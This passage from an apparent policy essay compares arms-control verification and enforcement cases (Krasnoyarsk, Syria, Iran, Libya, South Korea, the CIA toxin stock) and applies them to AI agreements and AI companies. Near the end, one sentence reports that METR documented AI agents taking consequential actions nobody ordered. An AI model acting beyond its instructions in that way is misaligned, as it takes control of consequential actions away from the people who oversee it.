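North Korea is the only clear case in which formal inspectors were the first to expose cheating. The government told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples from its laboratory indicated that it had done so several times. Even there, inspection was not the only source of evidence, because American satellites had monitored the site since the 1980s. Iraq's biological programme is a partial second case, but inspectors there had unusual powers because Iraq had lost a war.

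This record doesn't show that inspections are useless. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and until the 1990s the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared, so in several of these cases nobody had the job of finding the secret site. The table also leaves out programmes that inspections discouraged. Inspectors were often more useful after a tip, when they gathered evidence to confirm it, as they did in Iran.

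### How many people can keep a secret

Large programmes need many people, and each of them might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of this to judge whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so in that year is

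φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year, so the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had revealed and assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The first was the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had 30,000 staff, had run it for about six years. Those figures give p = 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same result. A scandal over faulty forensic work at the FBI, which involved 500 staff over six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest figure to favour the secret-keepers.

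| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 230 | 16 | 1.5% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 18% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 16 | 84% | almost 100% |

The last row roughly matches Biopreparat, which had about 32,000 employees and lasted sixteen years before Pasechnik left. But according to Zilinskas, cover stories hid the programme's real purpose from most of its scientists and technicians. If the same share of staff knew across Biopreparat as had special clearance at the Vector institute (30 of 4,200), about 230 people knew, and the chance of exposure in sixteen years was between 1.5 and 58 percent. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on who counts as an insider and which value of p applies.

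Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes a similar objection to the estimates of p. Far fewer people probably knew about the NSA programme than worked at the agency, which would make the true p higher. Hagen also points out that all three examples are secrets that came out. Including the ones that didn't, which nobody can count, would make p lower. There is no way to tell which error is larger, so 4.09 in a million is not a safe lower bound.

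The three cases are also all American, and p is probably lower in closed states, where people who talk risk harsher punishment.

A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes's original formula failed when the number of insiders changed over time. Some of his curves showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling over the years, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and the results for a constant number of insiders stand. The formula also treats an annual probability as an average number of leaks, which is slightly inaccurate. A more direct calculation, 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), still gives 18 percent for 10,000 people over five years, and gives 86 percent instead of 84 for 30,000 over sixteen.

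The model is most useful for comparisons. When p is small, halving the number of people who know roughly halves the yearly chance of a leak, so a government has a strong reason to keep its programme small and tell its staff little. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that such arguments cannot rule out small groups that never need to recruit anyone else.

### Leaks that failed

Hagen disputes Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to end a secret, citing Grimes's own cases. Before Snowden, a telephone company technician and two NSA employees had revealed parts of the agency's surveillance, and little happened. Snowden had documents, so the government could not dismiss him as easily. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee experiment in 1972, tried repeatedly before he succeeded.

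In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons programme, helped reveal that Moscow had developed a new class of nerve agents, the Novichoks, while it was negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The authorities arrested him the next month but dropped the case in 1994. The convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not include Novichoks until 2019, after someone had used one to poison a former Russian spy in England.

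Other informants suffered more. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave the London *Sunday Times* photographs of the plant. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a violation, but his punishment could still deter technicians elsewhere from informing. Hussein Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days.

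Informants can also lie. An Iraqi engineer, Rafid al-Janabi, reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped build truck-mounted factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports under the code name "Curveball", but did not let the CIA question him before the war. On 5 February 2003 the U.S. secretary of state, Colin Powell, used the story in his case against Iraq at the United Nations. A few days later UN inspectors visited the site that Curveball had described and found nothing to support him. The invasion went ahead in March. In 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had invented the factories and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

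Scientists doubted the true story about Sverdlovsk, partly because it came second-hand from a government with a motive to accuse. In the Curveball case, officials who already expected to find weapons believed a false story from a man they had not interviewed. Both errors would have been corrected sooner if investigators had been able to visit the sites early and had enough time to work properly.

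### Rewards and asylum

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by leaving. Other governments can reduce what informants stand to lose by offering them asylum, especially if it covers their families, and increase what they gain by offering money.

In the model, both would raise p. If a standing offer made each insider three times as likely to talk, the chance that a programme with 230 insiders would be exposed within sixteen years would rise from 58 to 92 percent using Grimes's highest estimate of p, but only from 1.5 to 4.4 percent using his lowest. Rewards would therefore help most where some people are already close to talking. They would do little where insiders believe in the programme or cannot get a message out.

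In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis abroad and to help their families leave too. But the inspectors withdrew in March 2003 without having taken any scientists out of the country. Their chief, Hans Blix, doubted that people would speak freely while they still had relatives in Iraq.

An offer also attracts people who make up stories. Suppose 2 genuine informants and 18 fabricators come forward. If checks pass 90 percent of the genuine informants and 10 percent of the fabricators, half of the accepted stories are false. If the checks pass half of the fabricators instead, five out of six are false.

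The American programme that rewards people who report securities fraud discourages false reports by paying only after the authorities have won a case and collected the money. The informant receives between 10 and 30 percent of penalties above $1 million. An arms control agreement could similarly pay only after inspectors had confirmed the violation, so that people would have little financial reason to invent one. Asylum is harder to postpone, because a genuine informant may be in danger from the first day. One answer is to protect informants immediately, whether or not their stories prove true, and withhold the money until inspectors have visited the site.

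## What happened to violators who were caught

Informants and inspectors can expose a violation, but other governments then have to stop it. Ikle doubted that they would do much. Forty years later, Roberts found that few violators had returned to compliance without a change in their own government. The best-known success is probably the case of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in which a new leader played a large part.

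### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

An American satellite first photographed the Soviet radar in July 1983, several years after construction began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Within months, the United States complained in the commission that the ABM Treaty had set up for disputes. The Soviet delegates continued to claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and added that nobody could judge its legality until it was running. President Reagan declared the radar a violation in a February 1985 report to Congress.

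The penalties were light. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the limits in SALT II, a treaty it had never ratified, but he promised not to deploy more long-range missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues found no American response aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was an essential condition for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty.

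After coming to power in 1985, Gorbachev tried to get something in return for giving up the radar. His government offered to stop building it if the United States stopped modernising its early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow called illegal. Washington replied that the ABM Treaty allowed it to keep and modernise them. Gorbachev then offered to remove the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides promised not to leave the treaty, which would have constrained Reagan's plans for a missile shield. In September 1988, he proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research.

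Washington rejected all of these offers. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it said it could not conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar existed. It also said it might declare the radar a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty.

Construction stopped in October 1988. In September 1989, a month before Shevardnadze's public admission, Gorbachev promised President Bush that he would take the radar down without conditions. Dismantling began only in May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). By February 1993 workers had cut the larger building from 19 storeys to five, and Russia had asked to turn the remains into a furniture factory.

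In Arms Control Wonk, Krepon attributes the outcome to Gorbachev's need for a treaty on long-range weapons, which the radar was blocking. Koch and colleagues also think that the prospect of better relations with the West mattered most and that Moscow might have held out longer under a different government. The Soviet planners who expected Washington to treat the radar as a technicality were therefore nearly right about the penalties, but they did not foresee that Washington would keep raising the issue until a Soviet leader wanted something Washington could withhold.

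### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. President Obama threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the convention within a month. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken all of it away by June 2014.

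Under threat, Syria quickly gave up much of its chemical arsenal, but President Bashar al-Assad kept part of it. Syrian aircraft began dropping chlorine, which Syria could legally own because it has many civilian uses. On 4 April 2017 they dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. After a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, American, British and French forces struck three more sites.

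The formal penalty took much longer. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the investigation that had blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. In April 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took away Syria's vote. According to the Oman Observer, the motion passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that the OPCW had never imposed this penalty on a member before, but Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it "largely symbolic".

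Investigators have not confirmed any chemical attack by Assad's forces after Douma, so the air strikes may have deterred him. But by then his army had recaptured the rebel areas around Damascus and had less use for the weapons. He also kept his hidden stock, so Syria was still in violation when rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

Syria's new government opened previously undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed a hidden cache that included dozens of bombs and rockets (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). By September the government had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

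The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's vote on 9 July 2026. DW reports that 67 countries sponsored the decision and that nobody opposed it. Under the 2021 penalty, Syria was to regain its rights only after completing a list of measures, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The council instead cited the change in circumstances since Assad's fall. The Syrian Network for Human Rights points out that the decision does not accept Syria's declaration as complete and leaves open who is criminally responsible for the attacks. The old government had never given in to the penalty, and the members were rewarding the new one for cooperating.

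### Iran

Britain, France and Germany began negotiating with Iran after the IAEA's findings of 2003, and Iran suspended most of its enrichment until early 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exiles had revealed Natanz. Iran kept expanding its enrichment program, from fewer than 200 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in the spring of 2006 to about 19,000 installed across its plants by 2013.

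The sanctions became much more damaging in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States penalised foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Oil exports fell by roughly half. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in 2013 after promising to get the sanctions eased. Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,000, limited its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and accepted closer inspection. The other governments lifted their nuclear-related sanctions and accepted that Iran could continue enriching, which Washington had long refused to do.

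Both the sanctions and the concession probably mattered. Years of sanctions without an acceptable offer had not stopped the expansion, and Iran had little reason to accept limits until it needed sanctions relief.

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer.

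On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025, though Russia and China did not recognise them. In June 2026 the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director said inspections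 would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

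The 2015 agreement left Iran with working centrifuges but let inspectors count its uranium. The bombing removed most of the known centrifuges, but the counting stopped. If Iran can still reach its uranium, a small hidden plant might be enough to finish enriching it, because going from 60 to 90 percent takes much less work than reaching 60. Nobody outside Iran can yet say whether the strikes ended the danger or made it harder to detect.

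### Why the response is so often weak

Governments can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it matters. America's allies accepted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the claim that Moscow was preparing a nationwide defence. Members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 thought the building was too unfinished to count as a violation. Roberts notes that some governments also find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to act on it.

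The best evidence of a violation is often secret. The United States did not publish photographs of Syria's reactor until April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed it, and it was similarly slow to name Russia's 9M729 missile. A government that protects its sources this way has more trouble persuading others to join a response.

Large coalitions are hard to hold together. Krasnoyarsk was the only success among the four cases that Koch and colleagues studied, and the only one that involved just two countries. During the Iraqi case, 59 states held temporary seats on the Security Council, and by the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions. Governments also care less about distant violations. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

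Enforcers usually want other things from the violator. Reagan wanted the INF Treaty badly enough to drop his own condition. In 1925 Britain and France signed the Locarno agreements, which settled Germany's western borders, without seriously trying to make German disarmament part of the bargain. Koch and colleagues suggest that the balance of stakes may matter most, since in three of their four cases the violator generally cared far more about the weapons than the enforcers did about the rules. Germany and Iraq also learned to give up just enough to satisfy the enforcers for a while.

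An injured state may also fear losing the agreement. In 1988 American officials argued over whether to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach, which would have allowed Washington to end the ABM Treaty. Ending it would have punished Moscow but also freed it to build the defences the treaty still prevented. The smaller the breach, the less it is worth ending an agreement over, so a violator can often get away with a breach that falls well short of wrecking the agreement.

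Failing to punish detected violators can greatly weaken deterrence. In the earlier example of Avenhaus's rule, where the loss was four times the gain, a detection probability of 20 percent was enough to deter cheating only because every detected violator suffered that loss. If only one in three does, and the others keep what they gained, the required probability rises to 60 percent.

### When compliance brings no relief

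Deterrence can also fail because a government expects punishment even if it complies. Suppose a government would gain 3 by cheating and lose 10 if punished. If it faces a 50 percent chance of punishment when it cheats and none when it complies, cheating brings an expected loss of 5, so it complies. If it also faces a 30 percent chance when it complies, cheating raises the risk by only 20 points and the expected loss by 2, so it cheats. Making punishment more likely doesn't strengthen deterrence if the risk rises as much for governments that comply.

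In the 1990s, the UN Security Council promised to lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq disarmed. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 a new American law made removing Saddam Hussein's government official policy. Saddam also had his own reasons for secrecy, so American policy does not explain all of his obstruction, but it left him with little to gain by cooperating.

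Iran's experience after 2018 is a clearer example, because the IAEA had confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 limits when American sanctions returned. By June 2025, however, Iran had enriched uranium far beyond those limits and had left questions about old sites unanswered for years. But it was also negotiating with Washington, and the next round of talks was two days away when the bombing began.

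Iran now has another reason to keep inspectors out, since their reports could show an enemy what had survived. In November 2026 it cited security concerns to the IAEA's board and objected to an American reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Rewards for informants can therefore make official inspections harder to arrange, though the objection may be a pretext.

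A government that expects an attack whatever it does has more reason to want a weapon that might prevent it. Threats therefore deter cheating only if they come with a believable promise to leave compliant states alone. That promise is hard to make convincingly, because a rival government can change its mind or lose an election.

### Libya and the use of rewards

Libya is the usual example of a successful reward. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya would not hand over the suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It suspended the sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed them over, but American sanctions remained and kept out the oil companies that Libya needed. When Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes in December 2003, the United States and Britain did not demand that he leave power. The United States ended most of its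 trade restrictions during 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to disarm, since it began in the same month that Libya approached Britain. The seizure of the *BBC China* that October probably helped. But Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who took part in secret talks with Libya in 1999, said the Libyans had offered to give up their chemical weapons then. Threats may have hurried a bargain that Gaddafi wanted anyway. His nuclear programme was far from producing a bomb, so he was giving up less than Iran or North Korea would have been.

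Libya's settlement was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared a stock of mustard agent, including filled artillery shells, that he had hidden from the OPCW.

Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 made his decision to disarm a less attractive example for other states. NATO aircraft supported the rebels because his forces were threatening civilians in a civil war, not because of his old weapons programmes. But North Korea's foreign ministry and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, both said that year that he had been foolish to disarm. Rewards can persuade a government to give up weapons, but the governments offering them cannot easily guarantee that they will still be friendly eight years later.

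Rewarding a violator for stopping may also encourage other states to start cheating. Threats avoid this problem, but they work best before they are carried out. Iraq cooperated more when it faced invasion in November 2002, whereas Koch and colleagues found that the air strikes of December 1998 reduced its cooperation. In 2013, Syria surrendered most of its arsenal to avoid strikes, but it kept the rest despite the strikes of 2017 and 2018.

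### Does the expected penalty predict cheating?

The table compares six cases. The second column gives the time from the discovery of the violation to the first serious response, not counting private complaints.

| Case | Time to response | What other states did | Did the violation stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, plans to produce plutonium | About a year | The United States threatened to withdraw its support | Mostly, in 1976 |
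| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | About 3 years | Ended restraint on other weapons, then refused a new treaty | Yes, seven years after discovery |
| Iran, hidden nuclear work | About 4 years | Sanctions, the 2015 agreement, then bombing | Limited from 2016 to 2019, unknown since June 2025 |
| Libya, centrifuges | About 2 months after the ship's seizure | Offered an end to isolation | Yes |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | About 11 years | The United States left the INF Treaty | No |
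| Syria, sarin attack of 2017 | 3 days | Air strikes, then loss of its vote | Only after Assad fell |

North Korea cheated, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons in spite of sanctions.

What other states could withhold from a violator seems to have mattered more than how quickly they responded. The fastest response in the table did not end the violation, while a slower one eventually did. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, and dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium separation plant after Washington warned that their whole relationship was at risk. Gorbachev wanted a treaty and Gaddafi wanted trade, both of which other states could refuse. Assad was fighting for survival with Russian help, and the OPCW could only take away Syria's vote in the organisation.

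These cases are better evidence about how to end violations than about what prevents them, because governments that were afraid to cheat do not appear in the table. Suppose 100 tempted governments expect a heavy penalty and 5 of them cheat, while 10 others expect a light penalty and 5 of them cheat. The heavy penalty cuts the risk of cheating from 50 percent to 5 percent, but a historian who studied only the ten violators would find five from each group and might conclude that penalties make no difference.

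Evidence about what violators expected is also thin, though it is fairly good for Krasnoyarsk. Koch and colleagues think that fear of a response somewhat restrained Germany and Iraq but stopped neither. For most other governments, historians have to guess the expected penalty from what happened later, which can mislead. Saddam, for example, suffered the heaviest penalty of all but most likely did not expect it.

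The penalty a state expects is therefore a plausible predictor of whether it will cheat, though the record supports this less firmly than Ikle's reasoning does. The predictor is most useful when an observer asks how differently other states would treat a government if it complied rather than cheated, and whether they control anything its leaders want. A long list of sanctions on paper is poor evidence on either question.

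## Violations by firms and agencies that leaders did not order

The threat of sanctions can deter a government only from breaches it decides on itself. Sanctions fall on a whole country, so the head of a laboratory or the owner of a company may hardly consider them. Either can commit an unauthorized violation for reasons that have little to do with national security.

An agency may care more about its own mission than about a rule that diplomats negotiated, as the German navy did when it began rearming in the early 1920s without telling the cabinet. Scientists may want to know whether a technique works, and a company may want the money. Leaders can make such violations easier by not asking questions. A minister who suspects a breach and orders no inquiry may benefit from the weapon and can later deny having known about it.

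### South Korea's laser experiments

In early 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a South Korean government laboratory, used lasers to enrich uranium. They had developed the method for separating other materials, such as gadolinium. They made 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium. On average it was about 10 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, but some of it reached 77 percent. A bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, more than 100,000 times as much.

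South Korea's safeguards agreement required it to report this work, and it did not. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the government said that it had discovered the experiments in June 2004, that only the institute's president had authorised them, and that about 14 scientists had taken part. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the institute thought it could hide the work from the science ministry because the amount of material was so small.

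South Korea disclosed the secret enrichment in August 2004, in its first declaration under an Additional Protocol that had taken effect that February. Such protocols require a state to declare much more of its nuclear activity, as Arms Control Today explains. Inspectors arrived a week after the declaration and learned that the country had also made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s without reporting it.

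The IAEA was already investigating an older experiment, in which scientists at a research reactor in Seoul dissolved irradiated uranium in 1982 to study how to separate plutonium from it. The IAEA found traces of plutonium in samples from the site in 1997, but South Korea did not admit the experiment until March 2004. The government said that this work, too, had taken place without its knowledge.

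Some of the evidence does not fit that claim well. South Korea refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still maintained that the laser research had involved no nuclear material. Officials who trusted the institute could have given those answers honestly, but apparently they did not check. The 1982 experiment also came soon after a period in which South Korea had sought nuclear weapons, and an official inventory listed the uranium as being in the reactor after the scientists had dissolved it. The claim of ignorance is therefore more convincing for the tiny experiments of 2000 than for the whole record.

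The IAEA attributed every reporting failure to South Korea itself, whoever had authorised the work. In November 2004, its board called the failures a serious concern (IAEA 2004), but noted that the quantities were small, there was no sign the experiments had continued, and South Korea was cooperating. The board made no formal finding of non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, later argued that this decision was mainly political.

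### The toxin in the CIA's storeroom

In February 1970 President Nixon extended his renunciation of biological weapons to toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. The CIA had a stock of them at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, which had developed poisons and delivery devices for the agency since 1952. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared for the project. One product was shellfish toxin. The CIA had coated a tiny drill with it so that Gary Powers, whose spy plane the Soviet Union shot down in 1960, could kill himself if he chose.

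Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's Chemistry Branch, described what happened next to the Senate's Church Committee (*Testimony of Nathan Gordon*). His division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, turned down a proposal to move the stock to a private laboratory, and the CIA then ended the project. Some days later an Army scientist telephoned and offered to hand over the CIA's 5 grams of shellfish toxin before the Army listed the stock for destruction. Gordon consulted two colleagues and accepted. They put the toxin in a freezer in a locked storeroom and did not tell their superiors.

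Gordon gave two reasons. The toxin had taken years of costly research and might be useful in medicine. He and his colleagues also regarded it as a chemical, so they thought an order about biological agents did not apply. The President's decision covered toxins however they were made, including by chemical synthesis, but the memorandum that spelled this out was secret, and Gordon testified that he never saw it.

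Richard Helms, the CIA's director at the time, said he had passed the order down orally. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Ambassador Richard Helms* (1975), he said he never checked because he had no reason to doubt colleagues he had known for years. When Church asked who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms replied that he had read about it in the newspapers, "in addition to everything else". His deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines, said Gottlieb had reported that the order was carried out. Gordon denied receiving any such order.

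The toxin came to light because a later director, William Colby, repeatedly told employees to report past activities that might be questionable, according to his testimony in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). A CIA officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project in April 1975, and on 20 May a search of the storeroom turned up roughly 11 grams. This included some of the Army's own toxin along with the CIA's. One Defense Department list had set aside only 2 grams for laboratory work.

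The Biological Weapons Convention had taken effect that March and gave members until the end of the year to destroy their stocks. So in May, keeping the toxin mainly violated a presidential order, but it would have clearly violated the treaty a few months later if nobody had reported it. No foreign government could realistically have found a few small bottles in a CIA freezer.

James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, expected other governments to accept that top leaders had not tried to evade it. But he thought they would be less willing to accept American assurances in place of enforcement provisions. He recommended putting such orders in writing and having officials certify that their offices had complied. He had heard that the Defense Department did something similar for the ABM Treaty.

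### Project Clear Vision

In the late 1990s the CIA feared that a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading germs was on sale abroad. After failing to buy one, it paid the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research contractor, to build and test a model. The New York Times revealed the project, called Clear Vision, on 4 September 2001. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger 2001) reports that the model had no fuse and lacked other parts a working weapon would need.

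The legal dispute is over the first article of the Biological Weapons Convention. Tucker (2004) explains in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the article's exception for peaceful work covers germs and toxins but not "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use them for hostile purposes. Critics concluded that a bomblet was illegal whatever the reason for building it. Otherwise, they argued, a state could collect every component of a biological weapon and call the work defensive. According to RFE/RL (2001), the White House replied that the research was purely defensive and complied with the convention. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer at the U.S. arms control agency, called this a "gross misrepresentation" of the convention. The wording leaves some room for the official view, because the CIA's contractor built its copy for tests, although the Soviet Union designed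 the original for war.

It is also unclear how much the leadership knew. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that lawyers, other agencies and Congress had reviewed all the work. But when a reporter asked about the bomblets, she said to direct questions to the CIA, according to a transcript on the Federation of American Scientists' website (FAS 2001). Tucker writes that some secret biodefence work under President Clinton went ahead without the full knowledge of the National Security Council's staff, but he does not say which projects. The United States also left Clear Vision out of the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange.

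On the public evidence, Clear Vision looks most like a dispute over wording that American officials secretly settled in their own favour. Foreign governments made little of it. Some European officials worried privately that other states could now defend suspicious work more easily, but a week later the attacks of 11 September drew attention elsewhere. Leonard told Brugger that marginal violations seldom become big issues unless some government takes them up for other reasons.

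### A factory for Libya

Private companies can also supply a forbidden programme in another country. In the 1980s a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, helped Libya build a factory at Rabta that made mustard gas. It disguised the exports as parts for a medicine plant in Hong Kong. The state-owned engineering company Salzgitter drew up plans for the supposed Hong Kong project.

When American officials raised the matter in late 1988, the West German government at first said it had no proof. Early the next year it admitted it had received warnings about the company long before. In 1990 a court sentenced the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison, and Germany tightened its export laws.

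No treaty banned possessing chemical weapons at the time, so the factory did not violate one. But the same methods would work for evading a treaty. The company wanted the contract, the false destination got the goods past customs, and officials were slow to follow up on what they had heard.

### When a state answers for what others did

A state can be legally responsible for a breach that its leaders knew nothing about, but the United Nations' articles on state responsibility treat public bodies and private companies differently. The table summarises the differences, with hypothetical examples for AI.

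| Who acted | When the state answers for the act | Example under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A government agency or official | Whenever they act in an official capacity, even against orders | A military laboratory trains a forbidden model |
| A company with official powers | While it is using those powers | A contractor that inspects data centres for the state hides a violation |
| A company acting for the state | If the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct | A ministry secretly commissions a forbidden model |
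| A company acting on its own | Only if the state later adopts the conduct as its own | A company trains a forbidden model for profit |

It is difficult to prove that a state controlled a group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' abuses because there was no proof that it had directed the operations in which they occurred. By the same standard, subsidizing an AI company would not make a state responsible for everything the company did.

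A state may still be at fault for failing to stop a private act. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court never established who had laid the mines, but it ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The wider duty, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but not to guarantee success. In 2011 a chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal applied this standard to governments that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. A government that passes suitable laws and enforces them is not liable for every breach by the company.

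A treaty can demand more than reasonable efforts from a government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban some research. Each member "prohibits and prevents" the banned research. Read strictly, this would put a government in breach whenever a rogue group did such research, however hard the government had tried to stop it. Under that reading, other states would not have to prove what happened inside the government, but some honest governments would become violators. Negotiators would therefore need to specify whether governments must prevent all banned research or only make reasonable efforts to do so.

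### AI companies as violators

Governments ran most of the weapons programmes described so far, but private companies do most advanced AI development. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore plans for violations by established companies and by academics or small groups with ideological motives, as well as by secret state projects. Scher expects the small groups to make slow progress, if any.

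An AI company could want to cheat even if its government did not. A better model would bring in customers and investors, and a company that suspects its competitors of cheating may decide that complying alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. The risk of a violation also grows with the number of companies. If 20 companies each independently had a 3 percent chance of breaking an agreement over its lifetime, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one of them did.

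Governments can respond by licensing AI developers and punishing them directly. Avenhaus's rule, which compares the gain from cheating with the loss from being caught, works for a company as well as a state. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by cheating undetected. If the only penalty is a fine of $2.5 billion, the chance of detection must exceed 80 percent to deter it. If the company would also lose its licence, for a total loss of $40 billion, any chance above 20 percent is enough.

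Criminal law can punish the people in a firm or agency who decide to break an agreement. In 2001 the United States proposed that members of the Biological Weapons Convention make possession of biological weapons a crime, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. Scher suggests that breaking an AI agreement could bring prison sentences. He guesses that a ban, if governments enforced it, would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. Laws do not always prevent violations, as Imhausen-Chemie showed when it broke Germany's existing export laws.

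Criminal law has less influence over software than over people. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR documented AI agents taking consequential actions that nobody had ordered.

### Smuggled and rented chips

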